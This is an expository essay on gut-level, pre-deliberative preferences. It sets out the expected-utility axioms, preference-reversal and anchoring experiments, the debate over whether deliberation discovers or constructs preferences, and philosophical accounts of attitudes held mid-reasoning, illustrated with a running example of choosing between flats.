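# Gut-level preferences before deliberation: what structure they have and how to model them

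## What a gut-level preference is, and what the standard theory assumes

A person prefers X to Y when she finds X better or more worth choosing. Decision theory, the study of how people choose and how they ought to, starts from such comparisons. Economists use them to predict what people will do and, often, to judge how well off they are. Most of this work assumes that people have already made up their minds. But people often favour an option on a first look, well before that point, and it is not obvious that the usual mathematics fits these early rankings.

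Suppose someone views two flats. Flat A scores 3 for space and 8 for quiet, while flat B scores 8 for space and 3 for quiet, so choosing between them means trading space against quiet. A third flat, A+, is A with slightly better windows. It scores 3 for space and 8.5 for quiet, so it is better than A. The viewer leans towards B the moment she walks in. After an hour's thought about how badly she sleeps, she may lean towards A instead.

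Her first lean is a pre-deliberative preference, which is a ranking of options that an agent has, or would act on, before thinking the choice through. "Gut-level preference" and "first preference" mean the same thing. Her reflective preference, or considered preference, is the ranking she holds after deliberation and is prepared to stand by.

Some philosophers define considered preferences more strictly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) quotes Richard Arneson's notion of "ideally considered preferences", the ones a person would have after deliberating thoroughly and calmly, with full information and no errors of reasoning. These are hard to identify. A reflective preference is only the ranking that the viewer actually ends up with, and it may still rest on a mistake.

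A snap reaction can count as a preference under the philosopher Daniel Hausman's definition. Hausman (2024), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, argues that preferences in economics are a person's own rankings of alternatives in light of everything that bears on her choice apart from her beliefs and constraints. Such a ranking is "total" because it covers all these considerations, unlike a "partial" ranking by, say, quiet alone. A total ranking may still rest on a whim and be abandoned on reflection. Angner (2018), in *What Preferences Really Are*, rejects Hausman's account and denies that economics needs an explicit definition of preference. Even so, Hausman's definition is useful for the flats example because it separates how much a ranking covers from how much thought went into it.

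### What a first preference is not

An economist who watches the viewer sign a lease for B can record a revealed preference, which is a preference inferred from choice. In the simplest version, X counts as at least as good as Y if the person chooses X from some set that also contains Y. The economist can't tell from the signature alone whether she thought for an hour or for a second. Her choice may not even match her ranking. If she wrongly believed that someone had already taken A, she could sign for B while preferring A.

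Watching the viewer choose repeatedly does not fully solve the problem. *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026) models a chooser in whom two cognitive systems are active at the same time. Because the systems interact, an analyst cannot recover the deliberate ranking from choices between pairs of options alone. The paper proposes adding a third option z and measuring how it changes the odds of choosing x over y. For the flats, the analyst would compare how often the viewer takes B rather than A with and without A+ on the list. In this model, the flat she picks most often may not be the one her deliberate ranking favours, so a welfare ranking based on choice probabilities can mislead.

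A stated preference is an answer to a question. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences, theorists can treat that answer as behaviour, like signing a lease, or as a report on the speaker's own mind. On either reading, the timing of the question matters, because someone viewing a home to rent gives her first preference if asked at the door but may give a considered one an hour later.

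Momentary desire differs from preference because it concerns one item at a time. The viewer can want B while standing in its large living room and want A while standing in its silent bedroom, and still have no ranking of the two.

A first preference also differs from random error. If her answers vary when someone repeats the same question, or if she ticks the wrong box, the deviation is noise around whatever ranking she has. But a first preference can be steady, in that she might lean towards B every time she sees the options and drop it every time she thinks. Economists disagree about whether the dropped choice was a mistake. Ertemel (2026), in *Directional Revision under Two-Horizon Deliberation*, notes that Breig and Feldman interpret revised choices as mistakes, and builds a model that does not assume this.

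### Three senses of "before deliberation"

The phrase "before deliberation" has at least three meanings, and much confusion comes from running them together.

The viewer may know every relevant fact and not yet have weighed her reasons. Bradley (2014), in *Decision Theory*, describes someone who has the full specifications of the latest Porsche and the latest Ferrari, can compare the cars on every dimension, and is still unsure whether speed matters more than safety or comfort. More facts would not help. The viewer is in the same position with the flats. Suppose she combines the two scores in a weighted average, with weight *w* on space and 1 − *w* on quiet. Flat A then scores 8 − 5*w* and flat B scores 3 + 5*w*, so B wins whenever *w* is above one half. But at first glance she likes B without having fixed any *w*.

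Ertemel's model isolates this kind of change by comparing one person's choices in two modes. The options, the facts and the ranking of the options on each of two dimensions are the same in both modes, and only the emphasis on the dimensions differs. For example, a planning prompt can shift emphasis from present benefit to long-run welfare.

The viewer may instead know exactly what she wants but not have done the sums. Suppose she has decided to take whichever flat leaves her with more money after five years, and she has both leases, the heating bills and the rail fares in front of her. Those papers already determine the answer. If she leans towards one flat before working it out, she has a pre-computation preference, which is one held before the agent has derived the logical or mathematical consequences of what she already knows. Standard models rule out this state because they assume logical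 omniscience, meaning that the agent knows every logical consequence of what she knows.

A gap in her ranking may mean different things in these two cases. The encyclopedia's entry on preferences calls a gap "uniquely resolvable" when there is exactly one way to fill it, for example by logical inference. The gap that the five-year sum would fill is uniquely resolvable. The gap left by weighing space against quiet may not be, since she could have several ways to complete the ranking, or perhaps none.

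People often hold views provisionally while they are still thinking. In *Credences and Suspended Judgments as Transitional Attitudes*, Staffel distinguishes transitional attitudes, which people hold during their reasoning, from terminal attitudes, which conclude it. Staffel argues that credences (degrees of confidence) and suspended judgments can be either, while beliefs are appropriate only as terminal attitudes. This argument is about belief, so applying it to preference takes an extra step. That step is natural to try, because someone who says "B, for now" when choosing between A and B sounds like they are reporting a transitional preference.

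The three conditions don't always occur together. The viewer can finish all her calculations and still not know how much she values quiet. She can also be settled on B without having weighed or calculated anything. Many snap judgments are probably like this.

Different literatures study different senses, and results for one do not automatically apply to another. Ertemel's model, from the economics of choice, covers only changes of emphasis and expressly excludes interventions that alter beliefs or perceived consequences. It therefore does not cover the case where the viewer does her five-year sum, finds that B costs far more than she imagined and switches to A. Work on agents who are not logically omniscient addresses that case directly. Staffel's question, from epistemology (the theory of knowledge and belief), is which attitudes are suitable at which stage of reasoning. This is a question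 about norms, so observed choices alone would not answer it.

### The four axioms and the theorem

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the standard theory of choice under risk in 1944. It concerns preferences over lotteries, which are options whose possible outcomes have known probabilities. A sure thing counts as a lottery with one outcome.

X ≽ Y means that the agent finds X at least as good as Y. She strictly prefers X to Y (X ≻ Y) when X ≽ Y but not Y ≽ X, and she is indifferent (X ~ Y) when X ≽ Y and Y ≽ X. The lottery *p*X + (1 − *p*)Z yields X with probability *p* and Z otherwise. The four axioms are as follows.

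| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | For any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them | X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X |
| Transitivity | If X is at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z | If X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z |
| Continuity | If X is better than Y and Y better than Z, some lottery between X and Z is exactly as good as Y | If X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then *p*X + (1 − *p*)Z ~ Y for some *p* between 0 and 1 |
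| Independence | Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which is preferred | X ≽ Y if and only if *p*X + (1 − *p*)Z ≽ *p*Y + (1 − *p*)Z, for every Z and every *p* above 0 and up to 1 |

Under Independence, if the viewer prefers B to A, she also prefers a lottery with an even chance of B or A+ to one with an even chance of A or A+. Both lotteries include the same half-chance of A+, so it should not affect her preference.

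If a ranking of finitely many options satisfies the first two axioms, completeness and transitivity, one can give each option a number so that better options get higher numbers. These numbers represent only the order of the options, so averaging them is meaningless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* shows this with two pairs of options, one numbered 2 and 4 and the other 0 and 5. If the options within each pair are equally likely, the first pair averages 3 and the second 2.5. Renumbering the 5 as a 10 keeps the order the same but raises the second pair's average to 5, which is higher than the first pair's.

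Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy all four axioms, including Continuity and Independence, if and only if there is a utility function *u*, which assigns a number to each outcome, such that she ranks lotteries by their expected utility. The expected utility of a lottery is the sum of the utilities of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The function is unique up to the choice of a zero and a unit. If *u* represents her preferences in this way, so does *a* · *u* + *b* for any positive *a* and any *b*, and no other function does. A proof that preferences obeying given axioms can be described by numbers is called a representation theorem.

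The flats show how the numbers arise. Suppose the viewer's first ranking is B, then A+, then A. Fix the ends of the scale at *u*(B) = 1 and *u*(A) = 0. To place A+, find the lottery between B and A that she regards as exactly as good as A+ for certain; Continuity guarantees that there is one. Say it gives B with probability 1/4. Then *u*(A+) = 1/4 · 1 + 3/4 · 0 = 0.25. Now a letting agent offers her a choice of two draws:

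- Draw 1 yields B with probability 0.3 and A with probability 0.7. Its expected utility is 0.3 · 1 + 0.7 · 0 = 0.3.
- Draw 2 yields B with probability 0.2 and A+ with probability 0.8. Its expected utility is 0.2 · 1 + 0.8 · 0.25 = 0.4.

If she obeys the axioms, she takes Draw 2, even though Draw 1 gives her a better chance of her favourite flat. Rescaling the utilities doesn't change her choice. With utilities of 5 for B, 2 for A+ and 1 for A, Draw 1 has an expected utility of 2.2 and Draw 2 has an expected utility of 2.6.

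These utilities summarise her preferences. They are not the scores for space and quiet, or amounts of pleasure. Bradley stresses that the existence of a utility function neither explains nor justifies the preferences it represents. So the theorem does not require the viewer to calculate anything. Someone who had never thought about a choice would count as an expected-utility maximiser if her rankings happened to satisfy the axioms. We therefore cannot dismiss the axioms for first preferences merely because forming those preferences involves no arithmetic.

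Hausman grants that someone with remarkably well-tuned gut feelings could in principle rank everything completely and transitively. But he finds such a ranking plausible only if the person reaches it by weighing many competing considerations, and since nobody does that fully, he treats the axioms as idealisations. The flats example also gives some reason to doubt that gut-level preferences fit the axioms, because the calculation above needed the precise judgment that A+ is worth the same as a gamble with a one-in-four chance of B and otherwise A. A viewer who has just walked through the door has very likely not made that judgment.

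Whether Completeness holds also depends on what is meant by a preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory points out that if preferences are simply dispositions to choose, Completeness follows automatically, as long as the agent must choose something. If they are judgments that one option is better than another, Completeness may not hold, because the agent may not have formed a judgment yet.

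Some assumptions behind such theorems are meant as requirements of rationality, while others, called structural axioms, are made because the proof requires them. Leonard Savage's 1954 theory, which derives both an agent's probabilities and her utilities from her preferences, assumes that she is not indifferent among all her options. This is a structural axiom and arguably not a requirement of rationality, since a person who cared about nothing would not be making an error. A structural axiom is harmless where it happens to be true of the agent, and whether it is true of her before she has deliberated is an empirical question.

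The question is which of the four axioms, if any, we can assume hold for a ranking that no one has yet thought about.

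## Does thinking find preferences or make them?

Suppose the flat viewer leans towards B at first but settles on A after an hour's thought. She may have uncovered a ranking she held all along, or she may have formed one during that hour. Axioms such as transitivity can describe her preferences before that hour only if she already had a ranking then.

In *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996), the economist Charles Plott defended the idea that people uncover their preferences. According to his discovered preference hypothesis, each person has coherent preferences but does not always act on them. Sugden (2024) explains in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self* that Plott accepts that biases can sway people who face an unfamiliar task. But Plott holds that with enough incentive and experience, they arrive at "considered choices" that reflect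 a stable underlying ranking. He counts reflection as well as practice among the ways people learn what they want.

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic began a line of research that points the other way. According to the construction view that grew out of their work, people assemble a ranking when someone asks for one, using whatever the question brings to mind.

Both views allow for erratic first answers that become consistent later, but they differ on what those later answers will be. If a stable ranking exists, different ways of asking should lead people to the same ranking once they have thought and practised, wherever they started. If people construct their rankings, the form of the question, or even an irrelevant number, can have a lasting effect on preferences that look perfectly orderly. An experiment that shows only that people become more consistent therefore can't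 settle the dispute.

### Choosing a bet and pricing it

The classic evidence that preferences are constructed comes from *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971), which asked people about the same bets in two ways. The bets came in pairs, each with a safe bet that had a high chance of a modest prize and a long shot that had a lower chance of a large prize. In one pair, the safe bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. On average, the two bets pay almost the same amount, $3.95 and $3.94.

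Participants first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. Later they priced each bet on its own, naming either the lowest price they would sell it for or the highest price they would pay for it. Someone with a single ranking should normally put the higher price on the bet she chose, but many people put it on the bet they had turned down.

| Experiment | Chose safe bet, priced it higher | Chose safe bet, priced long shot higher | Chose long shot, priced it higher | Chose long shot, priced safe bet higher |
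|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: 173 people, selling prices, imaginary bets | 8.5% | 42.5% | 45.9% | 3.1% |
| 2: 66 people, buying prices, imaginary bets | 26.1% | 27.1% | 34.1% | 12.7% |
| 3: 14 people, selling prices, real payoffs | 25.0% | 32.1% | 38.1% | 4.8% |

In the first experiment, 127 of the 173 participants reversed at every opportunity, putting a higher price on the long shot whenever they had chosen the safe bet. Indifference between the bets does not explain these reversals. Participants rated the strength of each choice from 1 ("slight") to 4 ("very strong"), and the safe-bet choices they later contradicted averaged 3.10, compared with 3.06 for the ones they didn't.

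Could these be slips? Lichtenstein and Slovic tested that idea with a simple model of error. Let *p* be the probability that a person truly prefers the safe bet, and suppose that she misreports her preference at one fixed rate when choosing and at another when pricing. Write *a* for the share of answers that favour the safe bet both times and *d* for the share that favour the long shot both times. Write *b* for the share that choose the safe bet but price the long shot higher, and *c* for the share that do the reverse. The error rates then cancel out, leaving

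*p*(1 − *p*) = (*ad* − *bc*) / ((*a* + *d*) − (*b* + *c*)).

The first experiment gives *p*(1 − *p*) = (0.085 · 0.459 − 0.425 · 0.031) / (0.544 − 0.456), or about 0.29, and the other two also give values above 0.25. But *p*(1 − *p*) cannot exceed 0.25, so no value of *p* fits any of the three. Even at *p* = 0.5, which comes closest, the model requires reversals to be equally common in both directions, and in the first experiment one kind was more than thirteen times as common as the other.

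This rules out one simple kind of noise. Richer models of noise can account for more, and Collins and James (2015) attribute the reversals to both the form of the response and random choice.

Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people attend to different things when pricing a bet and when choosing between two. Someone pricing a bet starts from the amount she could win and adjusts it downwards for the odds and the possible loss, usually by too little. Someone choosing between two bets has no such starting point. The second experiment, with 49 varied pairs, supports this account. The difference between the two possible losses correlated 0.82 with the number of people who chose the safe bet, but did not affect the two bets' prices differently. The ratio of the two prizes correlated 0.55 with the number who priced the long shot higher, and −0.03 with choices.

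Some participants described the same thing. One said that when choosing, he had picked "the bet which was more sure to produce some points", and that his assessment changed when he saw the long shot alone. Another had put a high price on a bet with poor odds. When the researchers reminded him of the odds, he replied, "I'm afraid I wasn't thinking of the 7 to 29".

The third experiment bears most directly on deliberation. Its 14 participants saw each pair three times. Before the last round, the researchers reminded them of their earlier answers and asked for a careful, final judgment. The participants then played the bets on a roulette wheel for money. Only the final answers counted, yet six people made the predicted reversal every time they could, and five more made it sometimes. The sample is tiny, but Lichtenstein and Slovic also found reversals when they ran the study with casino patrons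 in Las Vegas, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*. Collins and James note that reversals also persisted under the changes of method that David Grether and Plott introduced in 1979.

Reversals don't require gambling either. Brian Kim's *The Locality and Globality of Instrumental Rationality* describes a 1999 experiment in which Fischer and colleagues offered students two jobs. Job A paid $31,500 with 15 days' holiday, and Job B paid $36,500 with 5 days. Most students chose B. Later the researchers asked what salary would make a job with 5 days' holiday exactly as good as A. Most named a figure above $36,500, which implies that B's salary is too low to make it as good as A. Trading salary against holiday is much like trading space against quiet, so the flat viewer could easily show the same reversal.

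### Does practice bring out a stable ranking?

A defender of Plott can reply that people make mistakes when pricing a lottery ticket because the task is unfamiliar. We can test this by checking whether the mistakes persist once people get used to the task.

One way to teach people to avoid preference reversals is to make reversals expensive. If a participant values the long shot at $6 and the safe bet at $4 but would rather play the safe bet, an experimenter can sell her the long shot for $6, swap it for the safe bet and buy that back for $4. She is then $2 poorer and holds neither bet. *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 2007) reviews experiments of this kind. Chu and Chu found that people put through such trades learned to avoid reversals, even in new tasks. Cherry, Crocker and Shogren found that the lesson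 carried over to hypothetical lotteries over experiences such as seeing a grizzly bear. The training mainly lowered the price that people put on the long shot.

That fits the discovery view, since people may have realised they had been overpricing long shots. It fits the construction view equally well, because anyone losing money has a reason to make their answers consistent, whatever they think of the bets. Loomes and colleagues add that ordinary shoppers rarely face such traps except in confidence tricks.

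They therefore looked at markets where nobody exploits inconsistency and traders learn only from the price. Suppose a bidder's underlying value for a mug is $8. If she bids $12 and has to buy at $10, she loses $2 and has reason to bid less next time. If she bids $9 and the price is again $10, she has still bid too much, but she buys nothing and learns nothing. So on the discovery view, repeated trading should remove the errors that cost people money, particularly among the traders whose bids set the price. In their experiment, the usual gap between buying and selling prices shrank as the market went on, but preference reversals did not decline.

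Even if the gap between buying and selling prices shrinks, people may not be discovering their preferences, because they tend to move their bids towards prices they have already seen. Economists call this shaping. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. With more than three bidders, that price is above the typical bid, so moving towards it pushes bids up. In the matching auction for sellers, the price is below the typical asking price, so moving towards it pulls asking prices down. Buying and selling prices then converge even though nobody has learned anything about the goods.

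In an experiment with coffee mugs by Knetsch, Tang and Thaler, ten people traded in repeated second-price auctions, and buying bids rose while asking prices fell. When the ninth-highest bid set the price instead, buying bids fell and asking prices rose. If people had been working towards a fixed value for a mug, the auction rule should not have changed the direction in which they moved. Shaping is not always this strong. List and Shogren found only small effects in auctions for sandwiches with varying risks of contamination, and none when bidders had fuller information about the goods.

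Shaping may also explain some of the best evidence for Plott's view. In *The preference reversal phenomenon*, Grether and Cox (1996) found fewer and less lopsided reversals as second-price selling auctions were repeated. But Loomes and colleagues point out that asking prices in those auctions followed earlier market prices. Market prices can shift asking prices more for long shots than for safe bets, because a wider range of prices seems reasonable for a long shot.

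Repeated trading is also a narrow kind of experience. Braga and Starmer (2005), in *Preference Anomalies, Preference Elicitation and the Discovered Preference Hypothesis*, consider the possibility that the anomalies are errors in what people state, and they distinguish learning how an institution works from learning one's own values. *Preference Discovery* addresses the second kind of learning and assumes that the person already knows the objective facts about the goods. The viewer might well learn how much she minds noise by living in flat B for a year, whereas a series of auctions for the lease would mostly teach her how auctions work. The market results therefore count against the claim that trading experience generally reveals a coherent ranking, but they don't settle whether living with an option does.

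In *Rational Choice in Experimental Markets*, Plott concedes that direct tests can reject the standard theory but argues for keeping it because no alternative accomplishes as much. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman objected to the resulting division of labour, in which economics explains rational choices and psychology explains only the deviations. Sugden recounts Kahneman's comparison with eyesight, in which people's overestimates of distance in fog show that they use blur to judge distance in clear air too. Similarly, a bidder who starts from the prize in a bet may be using a habit that also produces her sensible answers.

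### Orderly preferences with arbitrary starting points

Orderly answers need not reveal a prior ranking. The most direct demonstration comes from Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec, who coined the term "coherent arbitrariness" in 2003. They showed business students goods such as wine, chocolates and computer accessories. Each student turned the last two digits of her social security number into a price, said whether she would buy each good at that price, and then stated the most she would pay. For a cordless keyboard, students whose digits were in the top fifth offered about $56 on average, compared with about $16 for those in the bottom fifth.

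An uninformative number had shifted the students' whole scale of prices. Yet nearly all of them agreed on the order within each category, valuing the keyboard above a trackball and the better wine above the ordinary one. Their relative values made sense even though the absolute ones were largely accidental, so an economist who saw only one student's prices would find nothing wrong with them.

The usual size of these effects is less certain. In 2012, Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis found only weak anchoring for ordinary goods and lotteries. In 2014, Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated another of the original experiments, in which people named a price for listening to unpleasant noises, and found a much smaller effect. Where anchoring does occur, repeated trading does not reliably remove it. Loomes and colleagues report that Ariely and colleagues found it persisted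 in repeated markets. The safest reading is that people often know which of two similar things they like better but have much less idea what either is worth in money.

In experiments published in 2004, Dan Simon, Daniel Krawczyk and Keith Holyoak asked people to rate features of jobs and later to choose between job offers that each combined attractive and unattractive features. As people began to favour one offer, they rated its good features more highly and its bad features as less of a problem, and they did the reverse for the other offer. These shifts began before people committed to a choice, so they were not just attempts to justify a decision already made.

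Fioretti (2009), in *Either, Or. Exploration of an Emerging Decision Theory*, finds in several separate lines of research that people decide by stressing what is good about the option they will choose and what is bad about another. He traces the idea to the economist George Shackle.

The flats show why this is awkward for the discovery view. If the viewer gives space a weight of 0.5, the two flats tie at 5.5. Suppose she leans slightly towards B, perhaps because the sun is out, and while she thinks, the lean raises her weight on space to 0.6. B now scores 6 and A scores 5. She can give a sincere reason for choosing B, but thinking produced that reason. Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues reported in 2008 that such shifts fade after the decision, so her weights may be different the next time she looks for a flat.

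### Are people more consistent when they go with their gut?

Two studies from 2009 suggest that deliberation doesn't make people's answers steadier, as we would expect it to if it uncovered a stable ranking. Loran Nordgren and Ap Dijksterhuis had people evaluate items more than once and reported that deliberation made the evaluations less consistent. Leonard Lee, On Amir and Ariely had people choose between many pairs of products and counted cycles, in which someone prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. People made fewer cycles when they relied more on their feelings.

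These two findings point in the same direction, but they concern different kinds of consistency, and neither implies the other. Someone can rank three flats in one order today and in the opposite order tomorrow without ever making a cycle, or can make the same cycle every day.

Gut choices may also be consistent because they leave out things that matter to the person. A viewer who judges flats by size alone will never make a cycle, because sizes come in a single order, and she will give the same answer every week. She may still hate living in the flat she picks. A viewer who thinks hard may notice a noisy road on Monday and a cramped kitchen on Thursday, and her weight on space may drift between 0.4 and 0.6, which is enough to flip her choice. She is inconsistent because she considers more of what matters to her. The inconsistency might disappear if she kept going until she had considered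 all of it, but participants told to think carefully may stop before then.

The conflict is with evidence that thinking can make people's answers more consistent. When Lichtenstein and Slovic confronted eleven people with their preference reversals in interviews, nine changed at least one answer. But noticing a specific contradiction is different from reflecting generally on one option, so it would not be surprising if only one of them improved consistency.

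Dijksterhuis is best known for claiming that people make better complex choices after a period of distraction than after conscious thought. Mark Nieuwenstein and colleagues found no such advantage in a large replication in 2015. Their study did not test whether deliberation lowers consistency, but it suggests that we should not rely heavily on any single set of laboratory experiments comparing choices made with and without deliberation. Present evidence does not justify treating gut preferences as simply a noisier version of considered ones, or concluding that they are closer to what people want.

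### Why first preferences are hard to measure

In all of this research, finding out what people prefer before they think requires asking them, which gives them a reason to think. Someone who says "B" after ten seconds may have spent nine of them constructing an answer. Asking again doesn't help much, because by then the person remembers the first answer and has had more time to think.

Forced choice creates another difficulty, because a viewer who has no preference yet must still tick A or B, and her answer looks the same as a real preference. Researchers can reduce this problem by asking people to rate the strength of their preferences, as Lichtenstein and Slovic did; 65% of their first group never rated a preference as "slight". They can also let people say that they are indifferent, as Fischer and colleagues did when students chose between jobs. But being undecided is different from being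 indifferent, and people can report a strong preference that they formed a moment earlier.

Time limits meant to capture people's preferences before they deliberate also make them guess. Suppose the viewer picks B 90% of the time with unlimited time, but under a five-second limit she guesses 40% of the time, and half her guesses are B. She will then pick B 0.6 · 0.9 + 0.4 · 0.5 = 74% of the time under the limit. A researcher might conclude that her gut-level preference favors A more than her considered judgment does, even though her ranking hasn't changed.

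A single choice also says very little about how strong a preference is. Someone who would pick B 95% of the time and someone who would pick it 55% of the time will both probably pick B today. Ten choices separate them well, since the first person picks B ten times running about 60% of the time and the second does so about once in 400 attempts. That calculation assumes that the ten choices are independent, though, and a person who remembers her last answer may simply repeat it. (Statistical models of noisy choice come later.)

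Asking for the same preference repeatedly, in more than one format, is probably the best available compromise. Lichtenstein and Slovic published an interview with a student who chose a safe bet over a long shot all three times. He priced the safe bet at 400 points each time, and the long shot at 500, 650 and 550. His prices for the long shot varied but always exceeded 400, so a random slip is a poor explanation of his reversal. His answers also fit a suggestion by Loomes and colleagues that some preferences are imprecise before anyone asks about them. He seems to have had a firm idea of what the safe bet was worth but only a rough one for the long shot, which would mean that he discovered part of his ranking and constructed the rest.

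### Choices people want to make by feel

People deliberate more about some decisions than others, and they think they should. *Deciding to be Authentic* (Oktar and Lombrozo) opens with Charles Darwin, who listed reasons for and against marrying. Many modern readers find that odd, though they would approve of using the same method to choose a pension.

Earlier researchers had explained such differences by how well each method works. Inbar and colleagues asked people about 25 decisions and found that participants recommended intuition more where outcomes are harder to judge objectively, with a correlation of about 0.85. Oktar and Lombrozo suspected that something else also mattered. They tested whether people favour intuition when a choice should express who they really are, and whether they favour it when a choice should signal commitment.

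Their first experiment, with 654 participants, confirmed that people prescribe intuition for some areas of life and deliberation for others, and that these prescriptions predict how they say they choose. In the second, 555 participants judged people who had decided by intuition or by deliberation. The method affected judgments of both authenticity and commitment, but only the judgments of authenticity varied across areas of life in the same pattern as the prescriptions. The third, with 631 participants, replicated the results and ruled out some other explanations. In the last two, with 177 and 526 participants, varying the importance of authenticity changed how far people recommended intuition and how willing they were to endorse advice from human experts or algorithms.

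These experiments concern what ordinary people believe about choosing. They don't show that a gut reaction is a better guide to anyone's real self, and Oktar and Lombrozo take no position on whether a real self exists. But the results complicate the comparison of first and considered preferences. If people tend to choose partners by feel and pensions by analysis, then comparing everyday intuitive choices with everyday deliberate ones partly means comparing choices about partners with choices about pensions. The viewer may also think that a home ought to *feel* right. She could then reflect for an hour, find that A comes out better on analysis, and stand by her initial leaning towards B, which would then be her reflective preference too.

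In emails that Sugden reports, Kahneman wrote that most people would say their "true self" is better expressed when they are cool and have time to think. He gave an informal example in which people imagine that they have lost either a theatre ticket or the same sum in cash, and say whether they would now buy a ticket. People who considered the lost ticket first often switched from not buying to buying once they considered the lost cash, while people who began with the cash kept their answer. So people sometimes regard one of their answers as better. But Kahneman also described people who contradicted themselves about a public health programme, depending on whether he spoke of lives saved or lives lost, and then had no idea which answer to keep. Sugden doubts the whole notion of a true self. The evidence doesn't support a general rule that people identify with their cooler judgment, or a general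 rule that they identify with their gut.

### Kim's argument against coherence across all preferences

Decision theorists often assume that a rational person's preferences should be consistent across all her choices. Kim argues that this requirement loses its justification if people construct their preferences as they go.

His example is a man called Steve, who prefers seafood to steak when planning a holiday and steak to seafood when choosing lunch. On the traditional picture, Steve has made a mistake, because both choices express the same set of standing desires. Preference reversals cast doubt on that picture. What people want depends partly on the problem they face, so coherence within each choice neither guarantees nor requires coherence among their standing desires.

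Kim argues that it makes no sense to say Steve *ought* to have a single ranking for all occasions, because nobody can have one. Any outcome might turn up in some choice, even owning a donkey in a blue hat, so Steve would have to evaluate complete descriptions of how his life and the world might go, and no human mind can grasp one of these. Kim compares the demand to asking people for a transitive ranking of dog whistles by how startling they sound, which makes no sense when people can't hear the whistles. He thinks restricting the demand to relevant considerations doesn't help, since almost anything could be relevant to a move in chess or to how one spends a weekend.

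He proposes instead that preferences need to cohere only within a single decision problem, relative to the goal the person adopts for it. The goal determines which values count and how to trade them off. A runner who aims to finish a marathon unless it does her lasting damage should rank finishing in temporary pain above dropping out healthy, and dropping out healthy above finishing with a permanent injury. Someone who reverses her preference between two jobs may have been thinking of saving when she chose and of travel when she named a salary, in which case each answer would be rational relative to its goal.

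This looks too permissive. Steve could adopt the goal of making money, and then be indifferent between two equally lucrative bets even though one comes with a flogging. Kim answers that people can also deliberate about which goals to adopt, and that Steve fails at this higher level. He can similarly criticise people who reverse their preferences, whom he calls flip-floppers, because they have no coherent strategy for choosing their goals across the two tasks. But he doubts that rationality always requires people to deliberate at these higher levels.

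Kim's case is strong against the idea that everyone should have a complete and coherent ranking of everything, but much weaker against the more modest demand that the preferences a person already has should not contradict each other. Nobody can survey all their beliefs, but it is still a fault to assert something one day and deny it the next with no change of mind. The modest demand applies only to rankings Steve has already formed, so it doesn't require him to grasp a complete description of the world. The bets in the reversal experiments involve only a few probabilities and sums of money, which anyone can take in at once.

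Kim could answer that the two rankings don't conflict, because each is relative to a different goal. That is plausible for seafood on holiday and steak at lunch, but less so for the bets. The participant who wanted to be surer of getting some points was arguably pursuing a goal, but the one who forgot the odds had left something out, which is hard to call a change of goals. Kim admits that it may be hard to say what the different goals are. Without independent evidence of them, almost any inconsistency could be explained as a change of goals.

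His empirical premise is also only partly true. People do construct many rankings on the spot, but the students who priced a keyboard very differently still agreed that it was worth more than a trackball. Where a preference stays the same however one asks, the traditional argument for expecting coherence across different choices is still somewhat persuasive.

The flat viewer, then, doesn't need an opinion on every flat in the city. But if she picks B when asked to choose, and would pay more rent for A when asked to name a figure, her answers conflict. No difference in goals will remove that conflict, because she has only one lease to sign.

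## Do the rules of rational preference apply before deliberation is finished?

The conflict between the viewer's two answers looks worse if she had made up her mind than if she was still thinking. People halfway through a decision often hold views that don't yet fit together, and we rarely call them irrational for it. Perhaps axioms such as transitivity don't apply to first preferences at all. The philosopher Julia Staffel has developed a detailed theory of this stage, though for belief rather than preference.

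### Attitudes in the middle of reasoning

Staffel distinguishes transitional attitudes, which are held during reasoning, from the terminal attitudes that conclude it. *Transitional Attitudes and the Unmooring View of Higher-Order Evidence* gives the example of a murderer who plants evidence against a man called Fred. Detective Fletcher looks over the evidence and becomes 90% confident that Fred did it, which is a transitional attitude. Without collecting anything new, she then goes through the evidence more carefully, notices that it doesn't add up, and ends with a terminal confidence of 2%.

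People typically keep a conclusion until they learn something new or suspect a mistake, whereas a provisional view can change as long as they keep thinking. They generally assert their conclusions and act on them readily, but hedge their provisional views. A viewer who favours B "for now" would not yet order furniture to fit its living room. People also usually revise related beliefs to fit a conclusion, but keep a provisional view separate from the rest of what they think.

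Staffel thinks different norms apply too. Standard theories judge an attitude by the person's total evidence, and Fletcher's total evidence cleared Fred from the start. By that standard, her 90% was unjustified, and she should have been at 2% before she noticed anything wrong. But suppose she had reached 2% early on through a policy of believing the opposite of whatever the evidence seemed to show. She would have had the right number for a terrible reason, so we need a standard that rates her actual 90% above that lucky 2%.

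Staffel proposed a standard for transitional attitudes, those held before deliberation is finished, in *Pro tem rationality* (2021), and *Suspension in Inquiry* (2024) spells it out. A transitional attitude is pro tem rational, or rational for the time being, if the person is using a permissible method to settle the question and the attitude suits both the evidence she has considered so far and how she has considered it. She can therefore rationally reach a superficial verdict after a superficial look at the evidence, provided that look is part of a process that can correct mistakes.

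Staffel's earlier paper gives the example that bears most directly on axioms, a logic student named Una. An exam asks her whether a formula is a tautology (true whatever the truth values of its parts), and it is. She is 50% confident after reading it, 80% after writing out a truth table, and almost certain after checking with a proof. Standard probability theory requires complete confidence in every logical truth. Her first two credences break this rule, but they seem right for someone who has worked out only that much.

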